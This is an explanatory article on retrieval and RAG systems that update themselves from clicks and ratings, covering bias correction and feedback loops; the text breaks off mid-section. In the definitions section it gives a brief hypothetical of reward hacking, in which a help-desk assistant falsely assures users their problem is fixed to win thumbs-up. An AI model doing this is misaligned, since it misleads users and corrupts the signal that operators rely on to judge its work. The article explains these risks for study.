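# Retrieval systems that learn from their users: drift, feedback loops and unverified updates

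## How a retrieval system changes through use

A retrieval system finds the few items in a large collection that are relevant to a query and ranks them. Web search engines do this with pages, and many AI assistants do it with documents that a language model reads before it answers. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of estimating relevance. Classical methods, such as the ranking formula BM25, look for exact matches between words in the query and words in the document. Newer methods use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the query and ranks the documents by how similar their stored embeddings are to it. A search for "can't connect from home" can then find an article headed "VPN login errors",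 although the two share no words.

This first pass is fast and rough, so many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that examines the query together with each candidate and reorders the top of the list. The re-ranker cannot bring back a document that the first pass missed. The components that select and rank documents make up the retriever, and the collection they search is the knowledge store.

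In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the few top-ranked documents along with the question and uses both to write its answer. The documents provide facts that were not in its training data and make it less likely to invent things. The answer also depends on the ranking, however. Rathee and colleagues point out that a model is prone to answer wrongly if it gets irrelevant documents or never gets the one with the answer.

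An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through tasks in several steps and uses tools, may also keep its own store. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as state that comes from earlier experience, outlives the moment that produced it, and later affects what the agent concludes or does. The paper distinguishes memory from context, which is whatever the model has in front of it now. This section concerns one kind of memory, a knowledge store that the agent writes from its past tasks and conversations and then searches like any other.

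### A help desk that learns

A company's staff might bring their computer problems to an assistant with a knowledge store of a few thousand articles on passwords, printers, remote access and so on. An employee asks a question, the retriever selects some articles, and a language model writes an answer with links. The employee can press thumbs up or thumbs down. When a problem looks solved, the assistant writes a short note on what was wrong and what fixed it, and saves the note for next time.

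The thumbs are a usage signal, a record from use that the system treats as evidence of quality. Clicks on the links and follow-up questions are usage signals too. An update is a lasting change that the system makes in response, and it can land in four places:

- The ranking. The system raises an article's score, or moves its embedding closer to the questions it has answered.
- The retrieval strategy. The system changes how many articles it fetches, or whether it searches once, several times or not at all.
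- The knowledge store. The system edits the content, or adjusts a score attached to each stored fact.
- Agent memory. The assistant saves a lesson, for instance that a certain printer error goes away after a driver reinstall.

Where the system stores a change affects how easily people can review it and how many questions it affects. A person can read a saved lesson and disagree with it, but a shifted embedding is a thousand slightly different numbers, which are hard to judge by reading. A new strategy setting can affect every question at once, while a new score on one fact affects only the questions whose search reaches that fact.

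### Moving an article toward the questions it answers

In *Online-Optimized RAG for Tool Use and Function Calling*, Pan, Li and Wang (2025) observe that most deployed systems freeze their embeddings after the initial training. If an article is poorly described, or staff start to phrase the problem it covers differently, the retriever keeps missing it. Their method adjusts the embeddings of the stored items after each interaction. It does not change the language model or the model that embeds the queries, which is often a commercial service that the operator cannot retrain. They designed the method for agents choosing among software tools, but it works the same way for articles.

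Let q be the embedding of the question and θᵢ the embedding of article i. The system turns similarities into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(q·θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·θⱼ)

It draws one article at random with these probabilities, shows it, and observes success or failure. A thumb can serve as the signal. It then changes every article's embedding by the rule

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η (pᵢ − sᵢ/pᵢ) q

where η is a small step size, and sᵢ is 1 if article i was the one on show and it succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the VPN article had a probability of 0.2 and solved the problem. The bracket comes to 0.2 − 5 = −4.8, and the article moves strongly toward the question. Had its probability been 0.8, the bracket would be −0.45 and the move much smaller, since the system already favoured it. After a failure sᵢ is 0 for all articles, and every one of them moves away from the question in proportion to its own probability. That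 includes the right article, which the employee never saw. A thumbs-down carries no information about what would have worked.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for differences in how often and how prominently articles appear. An article with a probability of 0.2 comes up one time in five, so each of its successes counts five times. Averaged over the random draws, the rule gives exactly the correction an engineer would make if they knew the right article for every question.

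Pan and colleagues tested this on five benchmark datasets with two commercial embedding models. Their main measure was Recall@10, the share of relevant items that appear in the first ten results. It rose by 1.3 to 9.6 percentage points when each query passed through the system several times. When each query passed through only once, which is closer to a live service, the gain was 0.3 to 2.2 points, though they had not retuned the settings for that condition. On questions that need several documents, final-answer accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.68.

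*BRAG*, a 2026 Apple paper by Movellan, Bilkhu and colleagues, describes a newer method that gains much more from repetition. The method keeps a few embeddings for each stored passage and moves them toward the questions that the passage has answered. It also estimates how useful each passage is, and the estimate fades when the passage isn't needed. The researchers tested it on a personal agent's memory, which held 20,640 passages after nine months of daily work with one user. On held-out questions, plain search put the right passage in the first five results 75% of the time and in first place 44% of the time. After learning, these figures rose to 98% and 97%.

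Those held-out questions were new to the system, but it had already trained on four other questions about each of the same passages. On a public benchmark of simulated users, BRAG did worse than plain search on requests that had no earlier feedback, putting the right passage in the top five for 32% of them, compared with 44% for plain search. Every other learning method in the comparison also fell below plain search. A variant that applies what it has learned only to questions close to earlier ones recovered most of the loss, at 42%. In the personal agent's memory, retrieval barely worsened for passages outside the training set. So the case for adapting is strong for needs that recur, as they do at a help desk, but how much retrieval worsens for rare questions depends on the design.

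The fading estimate also helps when a new help-desk article replaces an old one, since a new page has no past feedback. On two benchmarks where a new passage made an old one obsolete, methods that learned only from past feedback found the new passage about 70% of the time, no better than plain search. BRAG found it 80 to 86% of the time.

### Choosing how to search

An operator may prefer to leave the embeddings alone and tune the settings around them, usually with a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a slot machine with several arms and unknown payouts. The gambler earns something from each pull and also learns about that arm, so he has to divide his pulls between the arm that has paid best so far (exploitation) and arms he has seldom tried (exploration).

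Fu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRAG-HP*, applied this to RAG, with users' thumbs as part of the motivation. An arm is a combination of settings: how many passages to retrieve, how far to compress them, and which embedding model to use. With five, five and three options there are 75 combinations, so they let one bandit choose which setting to adjust and others choose its value. A standard rule for picking an arm a at step t is to take the one with the highest

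Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the average reward of the arm so far, N(a) the number of times the system has tried it, and c a constant. After 100 steps, with c at 1, an arm with 50 trials gets a bonus of 0.30 and an arm with four trials a bonus of 1.07. The rule thus keeps returning to neglected options until it has some evidence on them.

The reward in their experiments was a weighted sum of answer accuracy and savings on text length, and the bandit's performance depended heavily on the weights. They compared its top-ranked settings with those from an exhaustive search over two question sets. With nine tenths of the weight on length, their two-level bandit identified 72 to 84% of the best settings, and in the easier cases bandits needed about a fifth of the model calls of an exhaustive search. With nine tenths of the weight on accuracy, it identified 30 to 60%. Length is easy to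 measure exactly, but measured accuracy varies a good deal from one small batch of questions to the next. These were also benchmark questions with known answers, which give a cleaner signal than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from busy employees.

Other bandits choose whole strategies to fit the difficulty of each question, so that a password reset gets one lookup and a complex network fault gets several. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, review several such systems and warn that many rely on hand-specified proxies for a good outcome. These proxies may break down when the tasks or the mix of queries change. A bandit will settle on the setting with the highest reward, which benefits the help desk only to the extent that the reward tracks solved problems.

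### Passing feedback back to single facts

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to a whole answer, but the fault may lie in one stored fact. *EvoRAG* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to trace the fault to that fact. The system stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network whose entries take the form subject, relation, object. At the help desk, one fact might be that the marketing department uses VPN client B, and another that client B requires a new certificate. Together, these facts form a reasoning path that explains why marketing cannot log in from home.

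The feedback travels in two steps. First, a language model looks at the question, the answer, the retrieved paths and a rating from 1 to 5, and gives each path a utility between −1 and 1 according to whether it helped or misled. Two further checks, on whether the path contributed to the answer and whether it contradicts it, can block the update. Second, the system passes the utility on to the facts along the path. Each fact has a contribution score, and its priority in later searches is

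priority = (1 − α) × similarity to the question + α × contribution score

with the balance α also learned from feedback. A fact gains score when its paths do better than the average of all paths retrieved for that question, and loses score when they do worse. If an outdated entry still assigns marketing to client A, it may match the question just as well as the correct one, but after a run of bad ratings it sinks.

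EvoRAG also changes the graph itself. When every fact along a path scores more than one standard deviation above the average, it adds a shortcut between the path's two ends, and a language model writes the shortcut's label. The EvoRAG paper acknowledges that the label may be false, and the system relies on later feedback to demote harmful shortcuts.

Across three question sets, EvoRAG was on average 7.3 percentage points more accurate than three other graph-based systems. Its lead over the best of the three on each set was 8.0, 4.1 and 3.3 points. Reversing 20% of the non-neutral ratings lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, and ratings from ten doctoral students worked about as well as those from a language model.

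The set-up was favourable, however. The model that supplied most of the ratings had the true answers, which no help desk has. The practice questions came from the same regions of the graph as the test questions, to imitate many users asking about the same popular topics. The reversed ratings were random, so they tended to cancel out over many questions. They would not cancel out if most employees liked the same wrong answer. Fu and colleagues say that feedback shows how useful existing relations are but does not supply enough evidence to verify a factual correction.

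Updating an agent's memory is simpler. Guo and colleagues cite Reflexion, an agent that stores feedback as lessons in ordinary language, and Voyager, which saves working programs for reuse. The help-desk assistant similarly keeps notes on solved cases. If nobody confirms that a case is solved, the assistant has to grade its own work, which is a separate weakness.

### Why the data are not independent

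All these methods share one cycle. Let S(t) stand for the whole help desk in week t: its embeddings, strategy, knowledge store and agent memory. Let D(t) stand for the data from that week's use, meaning the questions, the articles on show and the reactions. An update rule U combines them into the next week's system:

S(t+1) = U(S(t), D(t))

The training data D(t) is a problem because the system S(t) helped produce it. Standard machine learning theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from a fixed source that the model does not influence. Under that assumption, random errors tend to average out, and a larger sample gives a better picture of future cases. Neither is guaranteed for a help desk that learns from its own use.

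Suppose two articles deal with VPN failures (the numbers here are invented). Article A solves 60% of them and article B solves 80%, but the original ranking favours A and the assistant shows only the top result. After 1,000 questions, A has about 600 successes and B has none, because nobody has seen it. With another 10,000 questions, we could estimate A's success rate to within about a percentage point, but we would still know nothing about B's. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also affects what the next employee sees, so 1,000 ratings provide less information than 1,000 independent opinions. The system's answers also change what people ask. Staff who got bad answers about printers stop asking about them, so their complaints disappear from the data.

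Online-Optimized RAG deals with part of this through its random draw, which gives B some chance of appearing. The smaller that chance, the weaker the method's guarantee. Pan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the method's total excess loss compared with the best fixed embeddings in hindsight. Each question adds a term to that limit that grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the probability of showing the right article. The term is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. A system that always shows its top result has no random draw, so the correction cannot work.

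Movellan and colleagues measured what happens when a system learns only from feedback on the passages it retrieves. In their main benchmark runs, every method received feedback on the top ten results from plain search. When BRAG instead learned only from its own top ten, a passage it never retrieved could never be labelled. BRAG's Recall@5 fell by about five percentage points on one benchmark and not at all on the other. This dependence does not always do harm, so its effect has to be measured case by case. Clicks add another distortion, position bias, because people click more on results at the top.

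Four terms describe what can go wrong, and the help desk example shows how they differ. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output shapes the data it learns from next. At the help desk, article A stays ranked first because it was ranked first before. The loop can be useful when the article that ranked first early on deserves that position.

Drift is a gradual departure from what was intended or true. For example, an assistant might shorten a saved note slightly each time it uses the note, until the warning to check a caller's identity before resetting a password is gone, even though no single edit looks like a mistake.

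Reward hacking means raising the measured signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. For example, the assistant starts ending every answer with a warm assurance that the problem is fixed. Users give more thumbs-up ratings, but just as many laptops still fail to connect.

An unverified update is one that takes effect without any check independent of the signal that prompted it. Such an update may well be correct. If a single thumbs-up moves the VPN article's embedding, and there is no other evidence that the move was right, the update is unverified even when the article is the best one in the store. An acceptance test, run on other questions before the change goes live, would provide an independent check.

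## What clicks and ratings reveal about relevance

Most of the methods described so far treat a click or a rating as a measurement of how good an item is. This measurement is biased even when every user is sincere. Clicks depend on which results users saw and in what order, and ratings come only from users who choose to leave them.

### Position and the click model

On a page of search results, clicks fall steeply from top to bottom. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) gives simulated click rates of 42% for the first result, 16% for the second and 4% for the tenth, which closely match the real logs of Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Part of the drop occurs because a good search engine puts better pages higher. The rest is position bias, which occurs because people start at the top and often stop before they reach the bottom.

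The position-based click model separates the two:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(relevant)

The first factor depends only on the rank, and the second only on the query and the item. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) calls the model foundational and attributes its continued use to its combination of simplicity and effectiveness. In this model, "relevant" means only that the result attracts a user who has seen it in the list, so a help-desk article with a promising title counts as relevant even if its instructions are useless.

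In a new hypothetical example, the help desk lists both VPN articles, A first and B second. Each appears to 1,000 employees, so each gets 1,000 impressions.

| | Article A (rank 1) | Article B (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who examine it | 90% | 30% |
| Share of users who find it relevant | 50% | 60% |
| Clicks | 450 | 180 |
| Clicks divided by examination rate | 500 | 600 |

A gets 2.5 times as many raw clicks as B, although B is the better article. The last row shows the standard remedy, inverse propensity scoring, which *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) adapted from causal inference. In that paper, "propensity" means the probability that a user examined the item. Each click is divided by this probability, so a click on A counts 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a click on B counts 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If N users get an item,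 a share θ examine it and a share r find it relevant, the expected number of clicks is N × θ × r. Dividing by θ leaves N × r, which doesn't depend on how many users examined the item.

Pan and colleagues' update rule also divides by a probability, but that probability is known exactly because the system draws the article itself. An operator can't directly observe whether a user examined a result, so the probability of examination has to be estimated.

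The method uses only the clicks, so nobody has to decide whether a missing click means "not relevant" or "not seen". Each click can also serve as a separate training example with its own weight, so the same question need not come up twice. That matters at a help desk, where people rarely phrase a problem in the same words. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on corrected clicks approached the quality of a ranker trained on full expert judgements.

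### Estimating who looked

A click log is not always enough to estimate examination rates. Article A's click rate of 45% could come from an examination rate of 90% and a relevance of 50%, or from an examination rate of 50% and a relevance of 90%. If A always appears first and B always second, no amount of data will show which is right. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) work out when examination and relevance can be separated in a common family of click models. Some of the same items, or items with similar features, must appear at different ranks, and these overlaps must link all the ranks together.

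An operator can create the overlap by swapping results for a small share of users. When article A is shown second, it gets about 150 clicks per 1,000 impressions instead of 450. Because the article is the same, users must examine the first rank three times as often as the second. The operator needs only this ratio to correct the click counts. Counting each second-rank click three times gives article B 540 clicks to A's 450, the same six-to-five lead as before.

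Joachims and colleagues did this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank down to the 21st, and estimated that users examined the least-viewed ranks about 12% as often as the first. They then trained one ranker on 21 days of corrected clicks and another on the same clicks without correction. They merged the two rankings into a single list and counted which ranking's results attracted more clicks. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the hand-tuned ranker already in service, it won on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83. This is good evidence that the correction works outside a simulation, though the comparison again relied on clicks.

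Errors in the estimated examination rates distort the corrected click counts. If the help desk believed that 40% of users examined the second rank, it would correct B's 180 clicks to 450, and A would wrongly stay ahead. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small examination rates did limited damage and still gave better results than making no correction, while underestimating them could be harmful. Making no correction amounts to assuming that everyone examines every result, which is an extreme overestimate.

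Most methods also return a single number for each rate, without indicating how reliable it is. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis train a model that gives a range of plausible values for each examination rate and each item's relevance. An operator could use these ranges to hold back updates based on very uncertain estimates.

### Exposure and variance

The correction also fails for items that nobody can see. An article that never makes the list has no clicks to reweight, and its examination rate is zero, so the correction would have to divide by zero. This is selection bias, and it also affects the unseen article in the previous section. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) notes that the proofs behind this kind of correction assume there is no selection bias.

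Rare exposure causes a milder form of the same problem. With 1,000 impressions, chance typically moves A's corrected count of 500 up or down by about 17, and B's 600 by about 40, so the gap of 100 is fairly reliable. If only 3% of users examined B, it would get about 18 clicks, each counted as 33. B's corrected count would still average 600, but it would typically be off by 140, and A would have the higher count about a quarter of the time.

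Engineers usually limit this by clipping, which sets a minimum examination rate. With a minimum of 10%, each of B's 18 clicks counts 10 times instead of 33. The corrected count varies much less, but it averages about 180, far below the true 600. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, remarks that most papers in the field prove their estimators unbiased, then run experiments with clipped versions, which are biased. "Unbiased" methods are rarely unbiased in practice because of clipping, imperfect models of behaviour and imperfect examination rates.

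An operator can instead vary the rankings deliberately and learn from each reaction as it arrives. Jagerman and colleagues compared this approach with correcting old logs, using simulated users. Correcting old logs gave the better final ranking when bias and noise were low. When they were high, it could make results worse for users, while varying the rankings still worked well. However, varying the rankings means that some people see results in an order other than the system's best estimate.

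### Clicks that come from trust

People sometimes click on a result because it is at the top and they trust the system that put it there. The discussion so far has ignored this and treated every click as a sign that the user looked at the result and found it relevant. Joachims and colleagues prove that random mistakes, if equally common at every rank, leave the order of competing rankers unchanged, given enough data. Trust bias makes mistakes more common near the top, so the proof does not cover it.

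In the example of the two articles, suppose that 20% of the employees who examine the first result and find it irrelevant click on it anyway, and that nobody does this at the second rank. Article A now gets 540 clicks, of which 90 come from trust alone. Dividing by 0.9 gives 600, which ties with B. With slightly more trust, the worse article would win even after correction.

No single divisor would work for every article in this position, because the right divisor depends on the relevance we are trying to find. To get A's true value of 500 from 540 clicks, we would have to divide by 1.08. But an article in the same place that is relevant to only 10% of users would get 252 clicks, which we would have to divide by 2.52 to get its true value of 100. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove more generally that when trust varies by rank,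 no reweighting of clicks can reliably put rankers in the right order.

The correction subtracts the clicks expected from users' trust in a position, then divides what remains to estimate relevance. At the first rank, an irrelevant article would still get 180 clicks per 1,000 impressions, because 90% of users examine it and 20% of those click. Subtracting 180 from A's 540 clicks leaves 360. Dividing that by 0.72, which is the 90% examination rate times the 80% of examinations in which relevance can still affect the click, gives 500. The same calculation gives 100 for the poor article.

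The operator now needs to know how many people look at each rank and how many click there regardless of relevance. Oosterhuis proves that, even with this information, corrections of this type can be unbiased only if the chance of a click at each rank is a linear function of relevance, which may not be true of real users.

### Who leaves a rating

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating avoids some of these problems, because the person has at least read the answer. But ratings introduce another selection effect, because most people don't leave one. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and solves 700 of the problems, and that 5% of the satisfied employees and 30% of the others leave a rating. Even if every rating is honest, the log will hold 35 thumbs up and 90 thumbs down, an approval rate of 28% for an assistant that solves 70% of problems.

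If satisfied and dissatisfied readers each responded at the same rate for every article, ratings would rank the articles correctly even though the percentages were wrong. The ranking can go wrong when these rates differ between articles. For example, new staff may thank the assistant for everything that works, while engineers write only when something fails. An article used mostly by new staff will then look better than an equally good one used mostly by engineers.

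Joachims and colleagues suggest that their framework extends to this kind of self-selection, using star ratings for films as their example. Ratings are easier to handle than clicks in one respect, because the system records who left a rating but cannot record who examined a result. Dividing 35 by 0.05 and 90 by 0.3 recovers the 700 and the 300. But the framework also requires that the chance of a response depend only on things the operator can observe. Here it depends on whether the problem went away, which is what the ratings were meant to measure. The help desk could find this out by phoning a random sample of the employees who didn't respond, provided most of them answer.

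### Clicks in Google's ranking

The US antitrust case over Google's search business put on record some details of how Google has dealt with these problems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit, contains notes of a conversation between Nayak and the computer scientist James Allan, an expert in the case. The notes describe Navboost, a signal that measures how often users click on a given page for a given query, broken down by location and device type. Navboost is essentially a large lookup table of counts covering the most recent 13 months. It is one of many inputs, as Google computes over 100 raw signals and combines them into a score for each page.

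Nayak also told Allan about an early signal, its name blacked out in the public version, that compared how often a link was shown with how often people clicked it. Google found that link position biased the measure, just as it gave article A an advantage over article B. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it would get more clicks, so using the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer then developed a version that accounted for position.

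According to the same notes, Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", because clicks are easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". This claim should be read with some caution, since Google's lawyers were on the call and the company had a reason to play down the value of clicks: it was then fighting proposals to make it share search data with competitors. The claim can still be tested, because if clicks were a good proxy, a model that predicts them better should also rank better.

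### A test on Baidu's logs

Until recently, researchers tested click corrections mostly on simulated users, who behave as the click model assumes. Baidu then released logs of 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022 and about 397,000 expert judgements of how well a page fits a query. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses these logs and judgements to test whether the corrections improve rankings as judged by experts.

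They trained on about 1.8 million sessions and tested on 6,985 queries for which experts had graded pages from 0 to 4. They measured two things. Click-prediction error is lower when a model gives high probability to what users actually did. DCG@10 is a score built from the experts' grades for the first ten results, with less weight further down the list, and higher is better. These are the results for models that score each page separately, using text features from the team's own language model:

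| Training method | Click-prediction error | DCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Examination and relevance fitted together (two-tower) | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Examination and relevance estimated in alternation (RegressionEM) | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.214 | 7.44 |

All three corrections improved click prediction. The first two brought no statistically significant gain in ranking quality as measured by the experts' grades, and inverse propensity scoring made the ranking significantly worse. No correction added more than 0.15 to the score across all the features and methods in this experiment. Training the model to order pages instead of scoring them one by one raised the score from 7.55 to 8.23 without any correction.

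The corrections had more effect on whole language models trained from scratch, often for the worse. The best of these models learned from raw clicks and scored 8.48. Adding inverse propensity scoring to the same set-up lowered the score to 7.45. The version that scores pages one at a time got 6.30 with inverse propensity scoring, below the 6.69 for a random order.

BM25, an old word-matching formula, scored 9.54 without any training, higher than every model trained on clicks. Hager and colleagues gave some of those models BM25's score as an input, and the best of these reached 7.81.

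Four different estimation methods found strong and similar position bias in the logs, so a lack of bias does not explain this result. A more likely explanation is a mismatch between training and test. The models learned from pages that Baidu had already placed in its top ten, but the experts also graded pages from much further down, among the top 1,000 candidates. A model trained only on good pages may never learn to recognise a bad one. Users and experts may also want different things, since an expert grades a page against a bare query, while a user has a purpose, a history and perhaps an answer from the previous search. The result shows that improving one measure does not guarantee improving the other, though not that the experts were right and the clicks wrong, and it applies only to Baidu and to corrections that deal only with position.

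A later paper, *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), reports results for models trained on 485,342 sessions from the same logs. Correcting for position alone again did not help. Raw clicks gave an nDCG@10 (DCG rescaled so that a perfect order scores 1) of 0.4948, and inverse propensity scoring gave 0.4925. But BM25 ranked second to last this time, at 0.4769. The trained models' inputs now included a relevance score from a strong pre-trained ranking model, which suggests that BM25 won earlier largely because the inputs were weak.

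Yu and colleagues also found that, among sessions with any clicks, about two thirds had exactly one and only about 1% had more than two, although most of the results were relevant. The simple click model doesn't account for people stopping when they have what they need, which leaves many good results unclicked. A method that allows for this as well as for position reached 0.5020, a small but real gain. *RewardRank* (2025) drops the explicit click model and trains one network to predict how users will respond to a whole list, then a second to produce lists that the first network scores highly. In a test with simulated clicks on Baidu's data, its lists had a 53.6% chance of drawing at least one click, against 52.5% for the best standard method, although they placed the originally clicked pages slightly lower.

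When the best pages are always on top, relevance and position become hard to tell apart in a search engine's click data. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues found in theory and simulation that a strong ranker does not by itself spoil the training data if the click model describes users correctly and items overlap across ranks. If the model is wrong, the ranker can amplify its errors, for example when the old ranker used information that the new model lacks. Pages at the top then get clicks for reasons the new model cannot represent, and it attributes those clicks to position.

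Clicks carry information that is hard to get elsewhere. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, trained rankers either on clicks or on relevance labels from a language model that had read the pages. On a second set of Baidu logs, the click-trained rankers did slightly better for frequent queries, with an nDCG@10 of 0.627 against 0.620, but the label-trained rankers did clearly better for rare queries, with 0.621 against 0.571. When many pages fit a popular query, clicks help identify the authoritative, high-quality ones, which a language model has trouble judging from the text. A rare query has too few clicks to learn from, and the main task is to find a page that matches at all. Training on both clicks and labels, weighted by how common the query is, beat training on either alone.

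## How rankings reinforce their own past choices

When a retrieval system keeps learning from its users, an early error can shape all the later evidence, including the evidence that might have corrected it. With a single click log, an operator only has to correct for position bias once.

### How a good article gets locked out

Suppose the help desk's assistant has shown article A thousands of times, enough to establish that it solves half of the problems it is meant for. Article B would solve 60%, but the assistant has tried it only once. That trial had a 40% chance of failing. If it failed, B's measured success rate is 0, and an assistant that always shows the article with the best record will never try B again.

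If B succeeds on the first trial, the assistant keeps showing it, but a run of bad luck can still pull B's average below 0.5. If ties go to B, the chance that its average ever falls below 0.5, including on the first trial, is two in three. The assistant soon corrects an overestimate because it keeps showing the article, but it never corrects an underestimate because it stops showing the article.

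The remedy is exploration, which means showing B occasionally despite its poor record. If the assistant shows B for 1% of the next 10,000 questions, it collects about 100 trials. The standard error of the measured rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. B's true lead over A is twice that, so B would still look worse only about 2% of the time. Inverse propensity scoring can't replace exploration, because without exploration B gets no clicks.

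A large randomised experiment suggests that real systems do get stuck in this way. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, showed them few, and so got too little feedback to correct the estimate. In their view, the campaign made the system test such videos on these users, and it then recommended more of them. Because the platform assigned users at random, the rise in use can be confidently attributed to the campaign.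 The explanation is an inference from how the feeds changed, but either way the system got better at finding videos that people would watch.

### Eight histories of the same songs

A live system has only one history, so nobody can check whether its top item would reach the top again. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of a music website in parallel (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Over two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each experiment, one group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

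In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them by number of downloads, much as a ranking built on clicks would. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that with random order, a participant had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the sorted list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

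Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has all the downloads. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the unsorted worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the sorted ones. Among people in the second experiment who saw no download counts, it was 0.19.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two groups of people choosing independently. Sorting the list increased this difference by about another 50%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that independent listeners liked best seldom did very badly and the ones they liked least seldom did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

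People in the sorted worlds saw both the counts and the order, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from position alone. A help desk usually shows no counts, so its feedback loop may be weaker. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people an inverted version of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the effect had limits.

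Users can do some of the exploring themselves. In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 mostly older people, who listened to about twice as many songs each. The outcomes seemed less unpredictable, and Salganik and Watts suspect that because people listened to so many songs, the most appealing ones were unlikely to go unnoticed.

### Retraining on the system's own data

Most research on repeated updates concerns recommender systems, which suggest items without a query. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. In every round, new items appear and each user picks one based on how much they expect to like it and its place in the list. The weight at rank n is n^−0.8, so an item in tenth place has to appeal about six times as much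 as the top item to be chosen over it.

The study compared four common kinds of recommender with a random order and with an ideal system that knows everyone's true tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and then retrained on all the data so far in each of the next 90.

Chaney and colleagues tested whether users were becoming more alike by pairing each user with the most similar other user and comparing the overlap in their choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above that level for every system except the random one, and it kept rising without any matching gain in how much people liked what they got. Users who were worse off generally had more overlap with the user they were paired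 with.

These users' tastes were fixed, but they came to choose the same items because the system kept ranking those items near the top. The system then treated those choices as evidence of taste. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data raised users' satisfaction and reduced the overlap in their choices.

Such logs also make poor test data. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing new rankers on choices people made under the old one gives an advantage to the rankers that most resemble the old one.

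A newer simulation supports only part of this account. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. Under most recommenders, purchases concentrated on a small set of products, but whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender.

### When tastes change as well

A system can change its users as well as its data. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose modelling the two sides as linked systems, each with an internal state of its own. For the help desk, this means adding a second equation to the one for the weekly update of the system's own state, S(t):

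V(t+1) = W(V(t), R(t))

Here V(t) is the state of the staff in week t, meaning what they know, like and ask about. R(t) is what the assistant showed them, and W describes how that affects them. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, only S changes. If article A's lead exists only in S, enough trials of B will remove it. But staff may have grown used to A's method and no longer want to learn another. Fresh data will then accurately record a preference that the system helped to create.

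Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse this second kind of change. Let μₜ(a) be a user's interest in item a at step t, and let ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ be the distance between the user's interests now and at the start, taken over all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

which means that the distance exceeds any limit we care to set, though it may shrink again in between. They are strongly degenerate if the distance itself tends to infinity, so that interests move away and never come back.

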